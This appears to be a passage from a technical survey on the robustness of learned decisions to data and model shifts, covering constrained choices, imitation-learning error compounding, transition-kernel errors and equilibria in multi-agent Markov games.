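Other work covers shifts in the model of the environment. *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems* (Altman and Gaitsgory, 1993) gives conditions under which the optimal value and policy are stable when costs, transition probabilities or the discount factor change. It also studies singular problems, in which both are discontinuous. *Continuity of optimal values and solutions for control of Markov chains* (Tidball, Lombardi and colleagues) examines whether optimal values and policies for discounted costs converge to those for long-run average costs.

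### Hodges' estimator

A threshold can separate unequal options without any constraint. Statisticians sometimes replace small estimates with zero, on the grounds that a small estimate is probably noise. Joseph Hodges's estimator shows how this can reduce accuracy. Given n draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, it returns the sample mean if its absolute value is at least n^(−1/4), and zero otherwise.

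With n = 10,000, the threshold is 0.1 and the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.01. If θ is 0, the estimator almost always returns exactly 0, so it beats the sample mean. If θ is 0.05, it still almost always returns 0, so its squared error is 0.0025. Scaled by n, that is 25, compared with 1 for the sample mean. The scaled error is about 68 at θ = 0.09 and falls to 1 at θ = 0.2. This estimator switches between 0 and 0.1, whereas the baker switches between decisions that score almost equally.

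More data do not remove the problem. With a million draws, the threshold falls to about 0.032, so the scaled error is 1 at θ = 0.05 but about 250 at θ = 0.0158. As n grows, the scaled error settles at 1 for any fixed nonzero θ, while the worst case over all θ grows without limit. An analysis that fixes θ and lets n grow will therefore not reveal the fragility.

In these comparisons, the data and the true value shift together. If only the data shift, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the true value is 0 and a faulty instrument adds 0.05 to every reading. Hodges' estimator correctly returns 0, while the sample mean has a scaled error of 26. Ignoring small effects protects against small errors in the data, but it also hides small real effects.

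### What the repairs cost

The company could respond to the jump at 5% in several ways. The table compares the earnings per parcel for each in the original warehouse, where the robots cannot tell sturdy parcels from fragile ones. The figures in brackets are the damage rates if the records are accurate.

| Rule | Recorded rate 4.5% | Recorded rate 5.1% | Recorded rate 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at 5% | €1.00 (4.5%) | €0.50 (0%) | €0.50 (0%) |
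| Margin: fast only up to 4% | €0.50 (0%) | €0.50 (0%) | €0.50 (0%) |
| Soft limit: excess damage costs €50 per parcel | €1.00 (4.5%) | €1.00 (5.1%) | €0.50 (0%) |
| Mixing, with average damage at most 5% | €1.00 (4.5%) | €0.99 (5.0%) | €0.88 (5.0%) |

If the records can be wrong by up to one percentage point, a safety margin that lowers the threshold from 5% to 4% ensures that true damage never exceeds 5%. Earnings still jump, but at 4% instead of 5%. The margin also reduces how often sampling noise leads the warehouse to choose fast handling wrongly, but it makes the warehouse reject fast handling more often when it is acceptable. With 1,000 inspected parcels and a true damage rate of 5.1%, the warehouse wrongly chooses fast handling about 48% of the time under the 5% threshold and 6% under the 4% threshold. If the true rate is 4%, fast handling is acceptable, and the warehouse chooses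 it about 95% of the time under the 5% threshold but only 54% under the 4% threshold.

Too much caution can also leave no acceptable option. If slow handling damaged 4.5% of parcels, the margin would rule out both speeds. Tian and Royset likewise object that distributionally robust methods can worsen the best achievable value or make a tightly constrained problem infeasible.

**Soft constraints.** A soft constraint allows the learner to exceed a limit but adds a charge for the excess. With the charge in the table, the warehouse switches to slow handling at a damage rate of 6%, where the charge for one percentage point of excess damage equals the €0.50 gained from speed. If the true rate is exactly 5%, a small recording error no longer affects the decision.

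Tian and Royset prove a general version, in which the decision-maker may violate a constraint by an amount u for a penalty that can be as simple as |u|/λ. As the shift shrinks, λ must go to zero, but more slowly than the shift. The solutions of this relaxed problem then approach those of the original, even where the original has no slack. In their example with the event of probability ½, suppose the recorded probability is too low by 0.0001. No x then satisfies the hard constraint, but with λ = 0.01 the solution of the relaxed problem is still x = 0, with a penalty of 0.01.

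Even with the charge, the warehouse's earnings jump at 6%, and the warehouse accepts up to 6% damage. If excess damage costs the company €50 per parcel, the jump in earnings is harmless, because the avoided cost offsets it exactly. If the limit is a legal requirement, the charge doesn't represent such a cost, and a policy with 5.9% damage is unlawful.

**Randomisation.** Of the options in the table that meet the limit, mixing earns the most, and it makes performance change gradually instead of jumping. It is acceptable only if the limit applies to the average. If fast handling is too dangerous for any individual case when its harm rate exceeds 5%, as it might be for patients instead of parcels, using it for 98% of cases is still too dangerous.

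With mixing, errors in the records also affect the actual damage. If the records show a damage rate q above 5% and the true rate is p, average damage is 0.05 × p/q. Actual damage is therefore about 11% above the limit when the records understate it by a tenth.

A company that cannot mix speeds could draw the limit uniformly at random between 4% and 6%. Expected earnings then fall steadily as the recorded rate rises from 4% to 6%, with a slope of 25. At a recorded rate of 5.1%, the warehouse runs everything fast with probability 0.45 and earns €0.725 on average, well below the €0.99 from mixing parcels. Each warehouse still runs entirely fast or entirely slowly, and some exceed the original limit.

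**Set-valued choices.** When options nearly tie, a learner can return several of them instead of one. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) develops this idea for classifiers. A classifier usually estimates a probability for each label and returns the label with the highest probability, an operation called argmax. Argmax is discontinuous at a tie, so the label can change even when the probabilities barely do.

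Their inflated argmax, which has a width η, includes a label if moving the list of estimated probabilities by a distance of less than η could put that label ahead of all others by at least η/√2. With two labels, it returns both when their probabilities differ by less than η/√2. For η = 0.05, this gap is about 0.035, so it returns both when the higher probability is below about 0.518. They prove that if two lists of probabilities are less than η apart, the resulting sets share at least one label. Among rules with this guarantee that always include the top label and treat all labels alike, none returns a single label in more cases.

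They use bagging to make the probabilities stable. Their experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They averaged 1,000 networks, each trained on half the data, then removed 500 training images one at a time and checked whether the new set of labels shared any label with the old one. The last column of the table gives, for each method, the share of removals that left no label in common on the worst test image.

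| Method | Correct single label | Average labels returned | Worst instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, argmax | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Bagging, argmax | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Bagging, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Neither remedy alone prevents the worst cases. Bagging does not remove the jump at a tie, and the inflated argmax cannot compensate for the large changes in a single network's probabilities. Together they removed every observed contradiction, but the share of images given a single, correct label was 0.7 percentage points lower than with bagging alone. The theorem's guarantee for these settings is weaker than the observed result, since it allows removals of up to 0.6% of the training images to cause a contradiction on any given test image.

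This guarantee, like the one for bagging alone, covers the removal of only a single data point. It also requires only that the sets before and after the removal share a label, so a change from {shirt} to {shirt, coat} still counts as stable. A person sorting clothes can look at an ambiguous item again, but a policy that must act immediately has to pick one label from the set, and any fixed rule for picking brings back a threshold. Where the learner's scores match the evaluation, this threshold is harmless because the options in the set nearly tie. Soloff and colleagues' method offers no such protection at the warehouse's 5% limit, where the alternatives differ by €0.50.

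## How does the effect of a shift grow when a policy acts over many steps?

Each action a policy takes affects the states it reaches later, so one small error can lead to many more. If the system damps disturbances, the effect of a shift stays bounded however long the policy runs. If errors persist, the loss can grow with the square of the time horizon. If the policy and the system together amplify errors, the loss can grow exponentially.

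### A wrong transition kernel

In a Markov decision process with discount factor γ, a cost incurred k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. If every cost lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) serves as an effective time horizon.

Suppose a learner estimates the transition kernel from data and follows the policy optimal under its estimate. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the estimated and true next-state distributions. Kara and Yüksel bound the policy's loss on the true system in terms of ε.

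To see how, we first run one fixed policy under both kernels. By the same pairing argument as for samples, the two histories differ after k steps with probability at most kε, so the expected costs of step k differ by at most kε. The total discounted costs then differ by at most

ε(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = γε/(1 − γ)².

The learner's policy is optimal under the estimated kernel, so the argument that limited SAA's regret to 2Δ applies here too, with this amount as Δ. Hence

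loss ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)².

Kara and Yüksel write the bound as 2‖c‖γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest error, where ‖c‖ is the largest absolute cost and the error is measured in total variation on a scale from 0 to 2. For costs between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so their formula is informative only for errors below (1 − γ)/(2γ). This limit is about 0.056 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99, or half as much on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting ½ from every cost halves ‖c‖ without changing any comparison between policies. Their formula then matches the bound above, and the limits of 0.056 and 0.005 hold on the scale from 0 to 1.

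The square in the denominator reflects a loss that can actually occur. Suppose a delivery robot can take a narrow path with no penalty or a wide path with a penalty of 0.05 per step. On the narrow path it falls with probability 0.001 per step, and after a fall it incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever. Its training records contain no falls, so it always takes the narrow path. With γ = 0.99, its expected discounted penalty is about 9.0, compared with 5 on the wide path. A fall can happen at any of the roughly 100 steps that matter under this discounting, and its consequences last for roughly 100 more. If the robot could get up after one step, the expected total from the same falls would be only about 0.1.

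The error ε in this bound can be much larger than the shift in the data, because ε is the largest error over all states and actions. If 1% of recorded transitions start in one state, a fault that corrupts 0.5% of the records could corrupt half of the transitions from that state. A shift of 0.005 in the data would then produce an error of 0.5 in the kernel, which is large enough to make the bound vacuous.

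### Small displacements of the next state

A simulator often places the next state slightly off its true position. In total variation, this error is as large as a complete change, so the bound gives no useful limit on its effect. The error is small in the sense of weak convergence, but Kara and Yüksel show that the optimal cost can then change discontinuously.

In their example, the state lies between −1 and 1 and starts at 1. The agent guesses the state at each step to minimize the discounted sum of squared errors, but its sensor gives it no information. From 1 or −1, the true system moves to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and from anywhere else it moves to 0. After the first step the best guess is always 0, which gives a squared error of 1 per step, so the minimum total is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). In the slightly wrong kernel, the first move ends 1/n short of 1 or −1. The state then moves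 to 0 and stays there, so the agent makes an error only once. As n grows, the predicted minimum total tends to γ. With γ = 0.9, the prediction approaches 0.9, while the true minimum is 9.

Guessing 0 is optimal under both kernels, so only the predicted cost is wrong here. The prediction can also be too high. Suppose the agent sees the state but can only guess 1 or −1. On the true system it always guesses correctly and incurs no cost. Under the wrong kernel the state soon sticks at 0, where either guess incurs a cost of 1, so the predicted cost tends to γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 for γ = 0.9.

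For F_n, another of their examples matters more, because there the prediction is perfect and the policy fails. The state lies between 0 and 2 and starts at 0, and every action moves the true system to exactly 1. Two of the three actions cost only the amount by which the state exceeds 1, while the third always costs 3. Under the wrong kernel, the agent can keep the state at 1 − 1/n, where it pays nothing. Its policy is therefore optimal from the starting state whatever it does at exactly 1, a state that it never expects to reach. If it takes the expensive action there, it pays 3 at every step after the first on the true system. With γ = 0.9 this comes to 27. (Kara and Yüksel give a formula that also charges for the first step and yields 30.)

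The table gives the costs for γ = 0.9 as the displacement goes to zero. In the middle row, the policy is optimal under the wrong kernel from every starting state.

| Example | Predicted cost | Actual cost of the learned policy | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent guesses without seeing the state | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent sees the state and guesses 1 or −1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy is arbitrary at a state it never expects to reach | 0 | 27 | 0 |

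Failures of this last kind can also occur when the next state is random rather than a single point. Kara and Yüksel construct kernels whose densities alternate between 0 and 2 over ever narrower strips, so that the probability of every event converges to its value under the true kernel, which is uniform. Under each of the constructed kernels, the agent can stay in half of the strips forever, and it learns nothing useful about the other half. The true system visits both halves equally often, and the policy's cost there tends to 1.25 per step instead of the optimal 0.5.

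### Conditions that restore continuity

Kara and Yüksel give conditions under which the optimal cost is continuous under weak convergence for an agent that sees the state. The cost must be bounded, non-negative and continuous in the state and action, and the available actions must form a closed and bounded set. Nearby states and actions must lead to nearby distributions of the next state. The guessing examples violate the last condition because a state that starts at 1 stays at distance 1 from zero, while a state that starts at 0.999 drops to 0.

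The estimated kernel must also approach the true one along every converging sequence of states and actions, not just at each fixed state-action pair. Otherwise the optimisation can select actions for which the estimate is still wrong. In one example, the next state is uniform on an interval of length 1. For every action u below 1, the true interval starts at 0 and the estimated one starts at u^n, which goes to 0 as n grows. But for any n the agent can choose u = e^(−1/n), for which the estimated interval starts at about 0.37 and covers the lowest-cost states. The predicted cost is then 1.10 per step, while the actual cost is 1.42.

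Good performance, unlike accurate prediction, also requires the learned policy to be optimal under the estimated kernel from every starting state. This requirement rules out the low-reward action in the table's last row. Alternatively, a learner can consider only policies that share a single limit on how sharply they change with the state.

An agent that sees only sensor readings needs a different extra condition. A small change in the state must change the distribution of readings only slightly in total variation. A sensor with normally distributed noise satisfies this condition, but an exact sensor does not. Noise helps because it prevents a policy from treating two almost identical states in completely different ways. When the condition holds, the costs under the two kernels converge uniformly over all policies, including the learned one.

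These conditions determine when a model learned from accurate data leads to a good policy. With finitely many states and actions, weak convergence and convergence in total variation are equivalent. If training keeps visiting every state-action pair, the recorded transition frequencies converge to the true transition kernel, and the learned policy's cost converges to the optimum.

With continuous states, recorded frequencies usually converge only weakly, so the learner needs some knowledge of the system's structure. Suppose the next state is f(x, u) + w, where the learner knows f but not the distribution of the random disturbance w. The learner can then compute each past disturbance from the recorded states and actions. If f is continuous and bounded, the kernel estimated from these disturbances meets the convergence conditions. If w has a continuous density, the learner can estimate its distribution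 in total variation, and the error in the kernel is then no larger than the error in that distribution.

Known structure also limits the effect of a shift. If the recorded disturbances come from a distribution at total variation distance ε from the true one, the kernel error in the limit is at most ε at every state, even at states that rarely appear in the data. The loss is then at most 2γε/(1 − γ)².

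### Errors that never fade

Discounting protects the agent from errors that take a long time to build up. In *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control*, Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel (2020) show that the same conditions are not sufficient when the agent minimises its average cost over an unlimited time. In their example, the agent has no decisions to make. The state starts at 0, and the cost is its distance from 0, capped at 1. The state never moves under the true kernel, but drifts by 1/n per step under the wrong one.

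With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.99, the drift adds about 1 to a discounted cost that could be as high as 100. But the drift raises the average cost from 0 to 1, however slow the drift is, because the state eventually passes 1 and stays beyond it.

Kara and colleagues restore continuity by adding either further regularity conditions or uniform ergodicity. Under uniform ergodicity, the influence of the starting state fades at a common rate under every policy, so the effects of past errors fade too.

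### Lipschitz dynamics and the value function

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that a policy expects to earn from there. If a shift in the training data changes the policy's action slightly, the next state also changes slightly, and the slope of the value function determines the resulting loss in expected reward.

Maran, Metelli and Restelli, in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, study systems in which moving the state and action by a total distance d moves the distribution of the next state by at most L_p·d in Wasserstein distance and the reward by at most L_r·d. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, two states at distance d lead to next states at most L_p(1 + L_π)d apart. The gap can grow by this factor at every step, while discounting shrinks its importance by γ. If γL_p(1 + L_π) is below 1, the sum of the effects converges,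 and the value of a state and first action has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L_r / (1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)).

Maran and colleagues show that an example with a single action attains this constant. The state s lies between −1 and 1, the reward is s, and each step multiplies s by 1.15 until it reaches an end of the range. With γ = 0.75, the slope of the value function at 0 is 1/(1 − 0.75 × 1.15), or about 7.3. With γ = 0.9, the product γL_p is 1.035 and the slope at 0 is infinite. Moving the state from 0 to 0.0001 then raises its value by about 0.034, or 340 times the displacement, and moving it from 0 to 0.000001 raises its value by about 0.0011, or 1,100 times the displacement.

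The value function is still continuous, but at a slower rate. A function f is Hölder continuous with exponent α, where α is at most 1, if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^α

for some constant C. An exponent of 1 gives Lipschitz continuity, and the square root has an exponent of ½. For a bounded range of states and actions, Maran and colleagues prove that the value function is Hölder continuous for every α below 1 that is also below

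−ln γ / ln(L_p(1 + L_π)).

In the example this threshold is about 0.75, although the paper gives 0.72. A policy that imitates another with an average action error of δ then loses at most on the order of δ^α, and the exponent in this bound cannot exceed the threshold in general. With α close to 0.75, reducing the error tenfold reduces the bound only by a factor of about 5.6.

The condition γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1 is rarely met in practice. It can be far too pessimistic because it assumes that the policy and the system always push in the same direction, whereas a good controller usually counteracts the system. For example, if the next state is 1.5x + u and the policy chooses u = −1.5x, every state leads to 0, so no error can last beyond one step. Yet L_p(1 + L_π) = 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, so the condition fails for any γ above 0.27.

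### Stable dynamics

The combined effect of the policy and the system on an error is a better guide. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed factor and then adds 0.001.

| Factor per step | Deviation after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.05 | 0.013 | 2.6 | 346 |

With a factor below 1, here 0.9, the deviation levels off at 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, however long the policy runs. After ten steps the three cases still look similar, so a short test does not reliably distinguish them.

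Stability can also make the loss proportional to the square of the error. Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, study learners that estimate the value of each action and then take the action with the highest estimate. The true values satisfy a consistency condition. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best action in the next state. Let δ be the largest typical amount by which the estimates violate this condition at any step. Standard analyses bound the loss by a multiple of δ. For a task of H steps, Duan and Wainwright prove that in stable problems the loss is at most of order

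H³δ².

Their proof compares the average violation along the optimal policy's path with the average along the learned policy's path. The loss is at most the difference between these averages, summed over the steps. In a stable problem, the two policies visit nearly the same states and take nearly the same actions, so most of the violation cancels. The violations are of size δ and the difference between the paths is also proportional to δ, so the bound on the loss is proportional to δ².

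The theorem requires estimates that are close to the true values. It also requires that small errors in these estimates cause proportionally small errors at earlier steps, and that small changes in the policy cause proportionally small changes in the states it visits. The constants that limit how errors in the estimates carry over to earlier steps multiply, so a constant of 1.05 at each of 100 steps contributes a factor of about 130. The bound H³δ² treats these products as fixed but still grows with the horizon H. If the task becomes twice as long, δ must shrink by a factor of about 2.8 to keep the bound the same.

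Since δ is typically of order 1/√n, the loss falls like 1/n. Duan and Wainwright observed this rate in a simulation where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They trained policies on sample sizes from about 36,000 to 442,000, with 80 runs at each size. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell with a slope between −1.08 and −0.91 (95% confidence interval), compared with −0.5 for the usual 1/√n rate. The training data had no shift. If a shift of size ε adds an error proportional to ε to the estimates, the theorem implies an additional loss of order ε² once n is large, which more data would not remove.

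### Imitation and quadratic growth

A policy that imitates a recorded expert trains on states the expert visited, but its own errors can take it to other states, where it has no examples to follow. Researchers call the resulting growth of errors compounding.

Older theory limits this growth. Suppose that in states the expert visits, the imitator chooses a different action with probability δ per step. Over H steps, it makes Hδ errors on average. If the loss per step lies between 0 and 1, each error adds at most H, so the average total loss is at most H²δ. With H = 100 and δ = 0.001, that is 10 out of a possible 100. Ross and Bagnell published a polynomial bound of this type in 2010. Maran and colleagues quote a discounted version from 2020, in which 1/(1 − γ)² replaces H². In 2024, Foster and co-workers showed that imitators trained with a logarithmic loss can in some settings avoid any dependence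 on the horizon H.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that these results require the imitator to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is possible for chess moves or words in a text, but not for steering angles. If the expert turns the wheel by 0.12 radians and the imitator by 0.1201, the imitator has chosen a different action. In their example, a learner estimates an unknown function with Lipschitz constant 1 from n exact examples. Its error can be as small as 1/n, but in the worst case it almost never predicts a new value exactly. The older bound then has δ = 1 and is useless even for a very accurate imitator.

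### Why stable systems can still amplify an imitator's errors

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors with continuous actions can grow exponentially even when the expert is deterministic, its policy and the system are smooth, and the system is stable both with and without the expert in control. Stability here means that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a factor ρ < 1 per step, up to a constant C. So if two sequences of actions from the same state never differ by more than δ, the resulting states never differ by more than Cδ/(1 − ρ).

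The imitator doesn't know the dynamics and cannot practise on the system. Its policy must be smooth, must depend only on the current state, and may add random noise only if the noise has the same distribution in every state. For a family of such problems, some learner achieves a small error δ_n on the expert's own states after n demonstrations. But for every learner restricted to these policies, some problem in the family has an expected loss of at least a constant times the smaller of

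1.05^H · δ_n and 1/(ML²),

where L and M measure how steeply the policy may vary and how sharply it may bend. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. The result covers behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning alike, because it restricts only the policy that the learner returns.

The proof centres on two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. In the following version, which uses one of the permitted parameter values, each machine has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and two control inputs, u and v.

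| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.875x + 0.75y + u |
| Next y | −0.75x + v | v |
| Expert's u | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.875x − 0.75y |
| Expert's v | 0.75x | 0 |

Both machines settle at zero if the inputs are zero, and both experts bring their machine to zero in one step. In the demonstrations x is always 0, so both experts choose u = −0.75y and v = 0. An imitator learns this response to y, but it cannot learn from the demonstrations how to respond to x.

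Suppose it chooses u = ax − 0.75y for some number a. The response to y cancels the influence of y on x, so each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a on machine A and by −0.875 + a on machine B. For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 on machine A and between −0.125 and 1.875 on machine B, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of x by 1.1875 per step on either machine, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 40 steps. Machine A would be stable without any control, but its stability depends on the interaction between x and y, which the copied response removes.

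With perfect linear demonstrations, x would stay at 0 and the instability would never appear. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of starting states, where the expert's policy is a complicated function that no finite set of demonstrations determines exactly. The imitator's small error there pushes x away from 0.

A shift in the training data can cause the same push. Suppose a faulty recorder adds 0.001 to every recorded value of u, which is a Wasserstein shift of 0.001. The imitator then adds 0.001 to u at every step, and after 40 steps on machine A, x is about 5 instead of 0. Until the cost reaches its maximum, performance becomes exponentially more sensitive to the shift as the task gets longer.

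### When imitation errors stay small

Exponential growth requires that the imitator fail to stabilise the system. If the imitator's own policy keeps the system stable, with constants C and ρ, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that its loss is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times its total error on the expert's states. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30, whatever the horizon. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to stabilising policies, although the search might be computationally expensive.

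If the system is unstable without the expert, loss can grow exponentially with the horizon H whatever policy the learner uses. Simchowitz and colleagues construct smooth problems in which every learner's worst-case loss grows like 2^H · δ_n until it reaches a constant, even if the policy has memory or arbitrary randomness. The number of state coordinates in these problems needs to grow only like the logarithm of H.

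More varied demonstrations can prevent the growth. If the expert's states at each step after the first have a sufficiently smooth and spread-out density, the imitator's loss is at most proportional to H times its training error, plus a term for the poorly covered edges of the distribution. This bound also requires the expert to stabilise the system, which need not be stable on its own. In the two-machine example, demonstrations with varied values of x would show how each expert responds to x.

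One way to obtain such variety is noise injection, which adds random noise to the expert's actions before the system executes them. Maran and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most proportional to the average action error δ, instead of δ^α, without assuming that the system is smooth. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, the constant of proportionality is 100,000, so the bound is informative only if the action error is below 0.002. The bound also compares an imitator that keeps adding the noise with an equally noisy expert, who may perform worse than the original expert. Maran and colleagues tested experts trained by three algorithms on three simulated control tasks. In at least seven of the nine combinations, they found no significant drop in the expert's performance with noise of standard deviation up to about 0.3.

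More complex policies can help as well. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several imitators on the system from their main theorem. During ordinary behaviour cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the policy performed worse when run, so anyone relying on held-out error, the usual check, would have thought training was going well. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values, accumulated less error. Policies that chose four or eight actions at a time and carried them all out before choosing again did better still. During such a sequence the policy does not react to its own deviations, so it cannot amplify them, and the stable system reduces them. On an unstable system, the deviations would grow during the sequence instead.

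## What changes when several agents learn, or when a policy alters its own data?

When several agents learn from slightly wrong data, each can still respond almost optimally to the others, but their total payoff can collapse. A small error can remove the equilibrium in which they cooperate or lead them to a worse one. When a policy changes the data its successor trains on, an error can also build up from one round of training to the next. How much it grows depends on how strongly the policy affects the data.

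### Nash and Markov perfect equilibrium

In a game, each agent's payoff depends on everyone's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A Markov game extends this to many steps, like a Markov decision process in which the actions of all agents together determine the rewards and the next state. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every policy depends only on the current state, and no agent can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. Games with finitely many states and actions have such an equilibrium, though its policies may be randomised. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a stated amount α by deviating.

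Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, prove that an equilibrium of a slightly wrong game is an approximate equilibrium of the true one. Suppose every reward is wrong by at most κ, and every next-state distribution by at most ε in total variation. If the agents adopt an equilibrium of the wrong game, no agent can gain more in the true game than

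α = 2κ + 2γεR / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of the rewards in the wrong game. Payoffs here are discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts them on the scale of a single step's reward. Without that rescaling, and with κ = 0 and R = 1, the bound is 2γε/(1 − γ)², exactly as for a single agent with a wrong transition kernel.

The bounds agree because the proof reduces the game to single-agent problems. If all agents but one keep their policies, that agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the others as part of its environment. The kernel of this process averages the game's kernel over the others' actions, and averaging cannot increase the kernel's error. The agent's policy is optimal in the process with the inaccurate kernel, so it is nearly optimal in the true one.

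In a numerical example with two agents, three states and γ = 0.9, rewards are wrong by up to 0.01 and next-state distributions by up to 0.05. The formula bounds the first agent's possible gain at 0.83, which is almost the whole range of its rewards. A refined bound uses how much the agent's expected payoff varies between states. That variation is less than 0.02 here, so errors in the next-state distributions have little effect and the refined bound is 0.034. The most the agent can actually gain is 0.0053.

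Sampling noise alone also makes an estimated game slightly wrong. Suppose a simulator supplies n samples of the next state for every state and every combination of actions. Up to logarithmic factors, Subramanian and colleagues show that an n of order

1 / ((1 − γ)⁴ α²)

is enough for an α-approximate equilibrium with high probability. For small α, a finer analysis reduces this to 1/((1 − γ)α²). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the simpler requirement by 10,000 and the finer one by 10.

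For α = 0.1 and a success probability of 99%, the simpler formula requires about 11.1 million samples per combination in the example. The finer one requires at least 833,348, depending on a constant that the theorem does not specify. Both requirements are very conservative. In most of 1,000 simulated runs with 833,348 samples per combination, neither agent could gain even 0.0001. The number of combinations is a more serious obstacle because it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations in every state.

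### How a small error can end cooperation

A bound on how much each agent could gain by deviating alone does not limit how much the agents lose together. The table shows one agent's payoff when two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 1 + x | 0 |

If x is negative, a lone defector earns less than 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If x is positive, each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. As x rises from just below 0 to just above it, the total payoff in the best equilibrium falls from 2 to 0.

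Now suppose the agents estimate x from records and adopt the best equilibrium of the estimated game.

| True x | Recorded x | What the agents do | Total payoff | Most an agent could gain by deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.01 | Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.01 | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | Cooperate | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Defect | 0 | 0 |

If x is truly −0.01 but the records show 0.01, the agents both defect, and an error of 0.02 in one payoff makes them lose everything they could have earned. The guarantee for approximate equilibria still holds, because mutual defection is an exact equilibrium of the true game. If the two values are swapped, the error helps the agents, because they cooperate even though each could gain 0.01 by defecting.

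Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether policies learned from a slightly wrong game always earn about as much as some equilibrium of the true game. In this example, they do not. With a true x of 0.01 and a recorded x of −0.01, each agent earns 1, while the true game's only equilibrium gives each agent 0. The policies do earn about as much when two agents have exactly opposed interests. All equilibria of such a zero-sum game give an agent the same payoff, and Subramanian and colleagues prove that an α-approximate equilibrium gives it at most α less.

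The jump has the same cause as the warehouse's jump at its damage limit. The requirement that no agent can gain by deviating is a constraint, and at x = 0 it starts to exclude cooperation, even though cooperation is still worth 2 more in total than defection. Adding a tolerance only moves the jump: if the agents accept any policies from which neither can gain more than 0.02 by deviating, they cooperate until the recorded x exceeds 0.02. This works if they keep their policies after training, but agents that continue learning may learn to defect for the small gain.

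### Switching between equilibria that both survive

Cooperation can also fail where it is still an equilibrium. For any negative x, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and what an agent should do depends on what it expects of the other. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 2q − 1 and defecting earns q(1 + x). Cooperating is better only if

q > 1 / (1 − x).

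To keep cooperating, an agent must expect cooperation with a probability of at least 67% at x = −0.5 and at least 99% at x = −0.01. A little doubt is therefore enough to end cooperation well before it stops being an equilibrium.

Suppose each agent treats the other as equally likely to cooperate or defect, and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. Both then cooperate if x is below −1 and defect if it is above. Game theorists call the selected equilibrium risk-dominant. As x rises past −1, the total payoff drops from 2 to 0, even though both equilibria still exist at that point and an agent that switched to defection while the other cooperated would lose 1.

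The two failures need different remedies. If both agents follow a rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, they avoid the switch at −1. But once x is positive, no selection rule can make cooperation an equilibrium. That requires either a binding agreement or a change in the payoffs, such as a fine for defecting.

Agents that learn separately can also select different equilibria, even when their data are perfectly accurate. Two robots that meet in a corridor pass each other if both keep left or both keep right, but collide if one has learned to keep left and the other to keep right. The sample sizes above apply when a single planner computes the policies for all agents. Subramanian and colleagues do not cover separate learners, because a game can have several equilibria.

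### When an equilibrium survives a shift

For agents that each choose one action without randomising, the largest payoff error that an equilibrium can withstand is easy to compute. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games*, prove that it is half of the smallest loss that any agent would suffer by deviating. The factor of one half arises because an error can lower the payoff for staying and raise the payoff for deviating at the same time. (Their own prisoner's dilemma example omits this factor.)

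At x = −0.01, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation loses 0.01, so this equilibrium withstands payoff errors of up to 0.005. Mutual defection, the worse equilibrium, withstands errors a hundred times as large, up to 0.5, because an agent that cooperates alone loses 1.

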